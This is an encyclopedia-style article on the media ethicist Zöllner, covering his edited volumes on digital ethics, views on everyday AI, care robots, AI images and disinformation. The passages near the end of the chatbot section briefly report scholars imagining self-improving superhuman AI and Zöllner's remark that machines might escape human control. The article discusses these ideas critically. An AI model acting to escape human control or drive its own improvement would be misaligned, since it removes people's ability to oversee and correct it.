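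The campus radio station, HORADS 88.6, broadcasts to Stuttgart on FM and trains students from several local universities. Zöllner has taught radio production there since 2010. His home page, last updated in July 2024, describes him as the station's chairman, as does the letterhead of a notice from HORADS 88,6 (2026). The notice's file dates from March 2026, but it advertises courses for February and March 2025. He is still teaching the radio course in winter 2026/27, so he is probably still chairman.

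The Hochschule der Medien's *Media Creation & Management* is a one-semester programme in English for exchange students. Only the publisher's profile describes Zöllner as the programme's coordinator, but the university lists him as the contact for winter 2026/27, so he probably still runs it.

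## Edited volumes and research on digital ethics and artificial intelligence

Zöllner edited most of his books on media and digital ethics with Petra Grimm. In *Ökonomisierung der Wertesysteme* ("The Economisation of Value Systems", 2015), they asked whether a "spirit of efficiency" had taken hold of everyday life. In the foreword, Zöllner surveyed theories of commodification, or turning things into goods for sale, and related them to the belief that the market drives everything a society does.

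Grimm and Zöllner (2018) made machines the main subject in *Mensch – Maschine*, which collects "ethical views" of the tense relationship between people and technology. Zöllner built his preface around a pop record, Kraftwerk's *Die Mensch-Maschine* (1978); he belongs to the International Association for the Study of Popular Music, according to Franz Steiner Verlag. He wrote that it was still open whether people would keep control of the "man-machine" or whether it would outgrow them and end up ruling them.

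Grimm and Zöllner edited the paperback *Digitale Ethik. Leben in vernetzten Welten* (2019) with Tobias Keber. It reached a wider public and went through several editions, and Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has distributed it since 2022. Grimm and Zöllner also edited *Digitalisierung und Demokratie* (2020), which contains a long essay by Zöllner on disinformation.

Grimm and Zöllner edited the next volume, *Medien – Ethik – Digitalisierung* (2023), with Harald Pechlaner of Eurac Research, a research centre in Bolzano. It grew out of a joint conference on how to design digital technology that uses fewer resources and serves social needs. The ten contributions cover a much wider range of topics, from software that helps youth welfare offices protect children to news photographs of a heatwave in South Tyrol.

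Two books followed in 2024, a large handbook and *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik* (Brink, Grimm and colleagues, 2024). The latter connected ethics with data protection law and included a part on the surveillance of children. Zöllner was one of its five editors but didn't write a chapter.

*Ethik der Digitalisierung in Gesundheitswesen und Pflege* (2025), edited with Grimm, covers robots and digital tools in medicine and nursing. It also presents a tool for assessing the ethical, legal and social implications of new technology, probably the automated questionnaire for early-stage projects that Jan Mehlich described in the 2023 volume. Mehlich wanted developers to learn from the questionnaire rather than treat it as a test to pass.

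### The handbook

The handbook began with discussions in 2021, when the editors thought that digital ethics was well enough established to need a reference work. Grimm, Trost and Zöllner (2024), in *Digitale Ethik*, arranged its 49 chapters in five parts:

| Part | Chapters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical and theoretical approaches | 9 | Duty-based ethics, utilitarianism, narrative ethics |
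| Values | 9 | Truth, autonomy, privacy |
| Discourses | 11 | Surveillance, discrimination, disinformation |
| Systems and technologies | 8 | Business models, robotics, autonomous driving |
| Fields of practice | 12 | Journalism, nursing, gaming |

In their introduction, the editors distinguish an ethics *in* the digital world from an ethics *of* it. The first covers questions such as how a person who feels dependent on a smartphone should live with it. The second concerns the people who design such devices, own the services and make the laws. The editors want digital ethics to cover both and to give reasons why something is good or bad.

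They also wanted to include non-Western theories. Zöllner wrote the chapters on Confucian and Zen Buddhist approaches, and one on digital diplomacy that links states' use of social media to the ethics of global communication. In the Confucian chapter, he looks at political, cultural and technological upheavals in antiquity as a possible model for understanding present ones. In the Zen chapter, he applies Buddhist maxims to digital life in a critical and non-religious way, guided by Byung-Chul Han's *The Philosophy of Zen Buddhism*, first published in German in 2002.

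The Zen chapter widens the field, but it appears in a handbook written for German readers. The editors concede that most of its authors are also German speakers, partly because of the cost of translation. Zen is also philosophically hard to reconcile with much of digital ethics, including Zöllner's, which aims to protect the self from companies that want to measure and steer it. Zen teachers deny that anyone has a fixed self. A Zen Buddhist might say that someone who worries about their data profile is too attached to an image of themselves.

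### People as data points

In *Paradoxien des digitalen Wandels* ("Paradoxes of Digital Change", 2024), Zöllner and Christoph Böhm argued for a "critical" digital ethics. They reviewed existing concepts and then looked at the digital economy, the design of technology, everyday life and culture.

Grimm and colleagues cite this chapter in the handbook for a process in which companies read and store data about individual behaviour, and society comes to accept this surveillance as normal. Certain ways of acting and seeing the world can then prevail. For example, a health insurer might offer a discount to customers who wear a step counter. At first, accepting is a private choice, but once most customers have accepted, anyone who refuses pays more and seems to have something to hide. Eventually people may come to think of health as a number of steps. If we judged the scheme only by whether each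 customer consented to it, we would find nothing wrong, even though nobody agreed to the new norm.

The argument explains how a norm can arise without anybody choosing it, but such a norm is not necessarily bad, so a critic also needs a standard for judging it. Zöllner's standard is that people are more than their data. In an essay for a general audience on the metaverse, the shared virtual world promoted by Meta and other companies, he criticises "data capitalism" for treating people only as data points and asks what a good life in such a world could be.

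Rafael Capurro, a founder of information ethics in the German-speaking countries, gives a philosophical reason for this objection in his preface to the handbook. He distinguishes *who* someone is from *what* someone is. A data profile can list what a customer is, such as a cyclist aged 40 with a good credit rating. Treating the profile as the person ignores a difference that Capurro takes from Immanuel Kant: things have a price, while human beings have dignity because they can give themselves laws.

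In a 2025 chapter on the "categorised human being", Zöllner adds that constant data analysis increasingly influences people's identities. Someone who is permanently linked with others acts from a "relational" position and is thus partly determined by them. The media theorist Christian Fuchs, who wrote the handbook's chapter on justice, instead starts from Karl Marx's idea that all human beings share a social, productive and thinking nature, which he draws on in *Grundlagen einer Ethik des Radikalen Digitalen Humanismus*. If Fuchs is right, ties to others are part of being human, and critics of social media would have to object to the companies' power over those ties rather than to the ties themselves. Zöllner's 2024 chapter on social media comes closer to this objection, since it examines business models as well as the features that can deprive users of their autonomy.

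His practical answer is digital competence, and another 2025 chapter outlines a model of it based on the idea of "digital citizenship". The handbook's editors describe the aim as a kind of literacy, the ability to notice a moral problem in digital life and then act appropriately. This would help someone decide whether to take the insurer's discount, but they would need to act politically to change the price of refusing it.

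Keber describes a harsher objection in his introduction to the 2024 volume on data law. Critics call digital ethics a "toothless tiger" and accuse companies of "ethics washing", or using fine principles as cover. One inventory had counted 167 sets of ethical guidelines by 2020, most of them about AI alone. Keber accepts part of this criticism and notes that European lawmakers are now regulating much of what ethicists used to discuss. But he thinks ethics committees can still give useful advice if they explain how they reach their conclusions and choose their members by clear rules. He points out that laws can be vague too. Four years after European data protection law began to require privacy by design, with fines for breaches, companies still didn't know exactly how to comply.

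### Getting used to chatbots

Zöllner's published views on AI mostly concern its place in everyday life. In a 2025 handbook chapter on the ethics of everyday AI, Jan Doria and Zöllner write that people often understand too little about how these systems work, and that media portrayals are sometimes unrealistic, swinging between utopia and dystopia. Doria had studied such portrayals separately for the 2023 volume. He examined 30 items from magazine programmes on ARD, a German public television network, and classed about a third as utopian and two thirds as dystopian.

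Doria and Zöllner call for an AI ethics with a vision of the good life and the good society. They name freedom, autonomy, justice, transparency and responsibility as principles, and consider human judgement indispensable. Each principle is hard to dispute, but they can conflict. A hospital might have to choose between a system whose reasoning doctors can follow and a more accurate one that they can't understand. The principles don't settle that choice, which may be why they insist on judgement.

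Grimm, Trost and Zöllner wrote *Roboter, KI-Systeme und Alltagswelt* as the introduction to *Mensch – Maschine revisited*. The book is a sequel to the 2018 volume and documents the institute's 2024 conference on robots in public places.

They begin by observing that very many people took up chatbots willingly, even enthusiastically, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They write that whether a particular answer is right or wrong is "almost secondary" to the fact that people talk to these systems, believe them and act on the answers. They take this idea from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who wrote that "the medium is the message", meaning that a medium changes people more by its presence in their lives than by its content.

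The change happens through habit. A technology encourages certain uses, and people gradually adapt to its step-by-step logic. According to the sociologist Armin Nassehi, they seldom object because digital technology usually works. The authors conclude that it hardly matters for this purpose whether AI systems can really act or feel, because people often perceive them as if they could and arrange their lives accordingly.

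Their most concrete evidence is a study by Yakura and colleagues of about 280,000 transcribed YouTube videos in which researchers talk about their work. The speakers often used words that chatbots favour. This is consistent with people adapting to machines, but some speakers may have read from scripts written with a chatbot's help. A change in vocabulary also doesn't show that people think or judge differently.

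Calling the correctness of the answers almost secondary also goes too far. That may be true for a historian of media, but it clearly isn't for somebody who asks a chatbot about a drug dose. The habit depends on correctness too, since people would presumably give up a system that failed them most of the time.

The authors are slightly less neutral about machine minds than their conclusion suggests. When they quote another research team on how AI systems "interact" with users, they propose replacing the verb with "operate", because the systems do not make decisions that presuppose consciousness. Yet if an AI system could feel, people would face the ethical question of what they owe it, which habit doesn't answer. The authors describe work by Robert Long and colleagues, which takes this possibility more seriously, as "moderately euphoric".

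They are calm about the fear that machines could destroy humanity. They trace it to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots rebel against their working conditions and exterminate mankind. Robots have long worked in factories, they note, without this happening. They expect machines to extend what people can do, although people may lose some skills.

In the 2023 volume that Zöllner co-edited, Marina Moreno, Adriano Mannino and Nikil Mukerji imagine billions of models with superhuman abilities working on scientific problems, including the improvement of AI itself. Progress could then become explosive, and the consequences would be hard to foresee. If such systems are possible, the long history of people getting used to machines offers little reassurance, because machines such as factory robots cannot design their successors. Zöllner had allowed for this possibility in 2018, when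 he wrote that the man-machine might escape human control.

### Handing over care

In *Mensch, Roboter, KI?*, Zöllner (2025) examined what people are willing to leave to machines in nursing, using eight in-depth interviews with people who look after relatives at home. From these he developed five scenarios for handing part of the responsibility to machines, ranging from care entirely by humans to the regular use of humanoid robots with AI support.

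The interviewees gave complex answers, and their everyday ideas of right and wrong differed. Interviews are a good way to find such differences. For example, a carer can explain why she would accept help with lifting but not with washing, a distinction that a survey with fixed answers might never have offered. Eight people can also be enough to show that a concern exists and that a designer should take it into account.

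Like Zöllner's group discussions with soldiers, the interviews can't show how common any view is, and the researchers don't claim that their sample is representative. People also don't always know how they would behave with a robot in the house. Someone who rejects the idea in an interview may change their mind after a year of interrupted sleep, and someone who likes it may end up returning the robot. Researchers would have to visit homes where such systems are in use to find out.

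A scale from less to more technology also leaves out what the technology is used for. *Buergererklaerung Robotik in der Altenpflege*, a German citizens' declaration on robots in elder care, separates robots that carry and fetch things from "social" robots that play or talk with people. It records the hope that robots will relieve carers and let old people live at home for longer, but also ethical worries about machines meant to satisfy the need for closeness and company. By this reasoning, a simple talking toy could raise more doubts than a sophisticated hoist.

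If a daughter lets a robot lift her father and it drops him, nobody will blame the robot in the way they might blame her. Christopher Koska and Michael Reder, writing about child protection in the 2023 volume, insist on distinguishing between calculating, deciding and acting. A machine might calculate a risk while a person decides what to do. Blurring these steps risks what Zöllner calls a gradual "diffusion" of responsibility, in which the family relies on the robot, its maker relies on the family, and nobody is really watching. The volume's editors had made a similar complaint about governments, writing that faith in AI systems can amount to a denial of responsibility.

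### Pictures and their makers

Zöllner also studies pictures, often with the documentary method of the sociologist Ralf Bohnsack. A researcher first describes what a picture shows, then how its makers composed it, such as how they grouped people and framed the picture. The researcher then uses the composition to infer attitudes that the makers took for granted and might never have put into words.

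In a 2019 chapter, he applied the method to a photograph of Prince William and his wife, Catherine, presenting their newborn son, which media around the world had printed in 2013. The chapter's title calls the photograph "The Picnic of Bucklebury" and describes it as a genre picture (a painting term for a scene of everyday life) about successful rule in the media age. In other words, an apparently private family snapshot can help a monarchy look natural. The method's weakness is that another interpreter might see something else. It is also hard to tell whether a public relations picture reflects an unspoken attitude or a planned message.

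It is unclear whose attitudes a picture made by AI could reveal. Zöllner's chapter "Prompting Imagistic Images" (2025) describes the people who make such pictures as shepherds. The comparison goes back to the philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1980 called the worker in an automated plant an "object shepherd". Anders played on the German words *Wärter* (a guard) and *Warter* (somebody who services a machine). In his account, the worker thinks he is in charge of the machine but mostly looks after it.

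The comparison suits a user who types a request and accepts the result, but it suits others less well. In *On Vector Agency*, Arielli describes a range of control that runs from writing prompts through selecting and editing pictures to adjusting the model itself. Somebody who rejects fifty pictures and repaints the next is doing more than tending a machine. Arielli also thinks that agency is spread across people, models, data and interfaces. This conflicts with the view in *Mensch – Maschine revisited* that artificial systems merely operate.

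Philipsen (2025), in *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI*, pays less attention to the user. She argues that the tools are governed by assumptions about art, such as the belief that some images are simply "natural" and the habit of ranking text and image against each other. If so, a researcher could still apply something like Bohnsack's method to an AI picture, but the picture might reveal more about the tool's assumptions than about the person who typed the prompt.

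### Fake news and nihilism

In the chapter on AI pictures, Zöllner discusses truth and kitsch, which he had already connected in a 2020 essay on disinformation whose title translates as "Sticky Falseness: Disinformation as the Nihilistic Kitsch of Digitality". He returned to the subject in a 2026 chapter on fake news and conspiracy narratives. Zöllner argues that ideas of truth have become increasingly shaky in modern times, and that disinformation and lies express a nihilistic attitude in society, the view that nothing is really true or valuable.

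Laura Braxmaier, a graduate of the Hochschule der Medien, offers some support in the 2023 volume. For her bachelor's thesis she interviewed six supporters of Querdenken 711, a Stuttgart protest movement from the Covid-19 pandemic. The more strongly they believed in conspiracies, the more nihilistic their statements were. But she interviewed only people from the movement, and six cases can't show whether nihilism leads to conspiracy beliefs, results from them or merely accompanies them.

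An obvious objection to the theory is that people who believe a secret group planned the pandemic think they have found the truth and that others are hiding it, not that truth is an illusion. Zöllner could reply that these people have given up on shared ways of testing a claim, which is a narrower and more plausible kind of nihilism.

Figures that Grimm and colleagues quote in the 2023 volume also cast doubt on the idea of a general loss of faith in truth. Between 2008 and 2019, the share of Germans who distrusted the media on important matters rose from 9 to 28 percent, while the share who trusted them rose from 29 to 43 percent. People took sides, and more of them moved towards trust than that idea would lead one to expect. The editors also mention a cause unrelated to people's attitudes to truth, which is that websites can now use AI to produce false or worthless articles in bulk.

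A 2025 introduction to a journal section on content moderation, also listed among Zöllner's works on PhilPeople, warns that platforms often present deleting content as neutral, although it involves contested power, and that there are no sound ways yet to assess the effects on freedom of expression.

In the 2023 volume, Zöllner analysed a social media dispute about a public bookcase in the Ruhr region, which a civic association had put up so that anyone could take books for free. Some residents accused others of "looting" it by taking too many. Zöllner found factual errors, irrational claims and a "self-referential moralism" in the discussion. These residents were hardly nihilists, since they cared a great deal about right and wrong and were sure of their facts. In a second chapter, published in 2026, he reports that the operator responded to the rumours and began stamping the books as loans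 to stop anyone reselling them.
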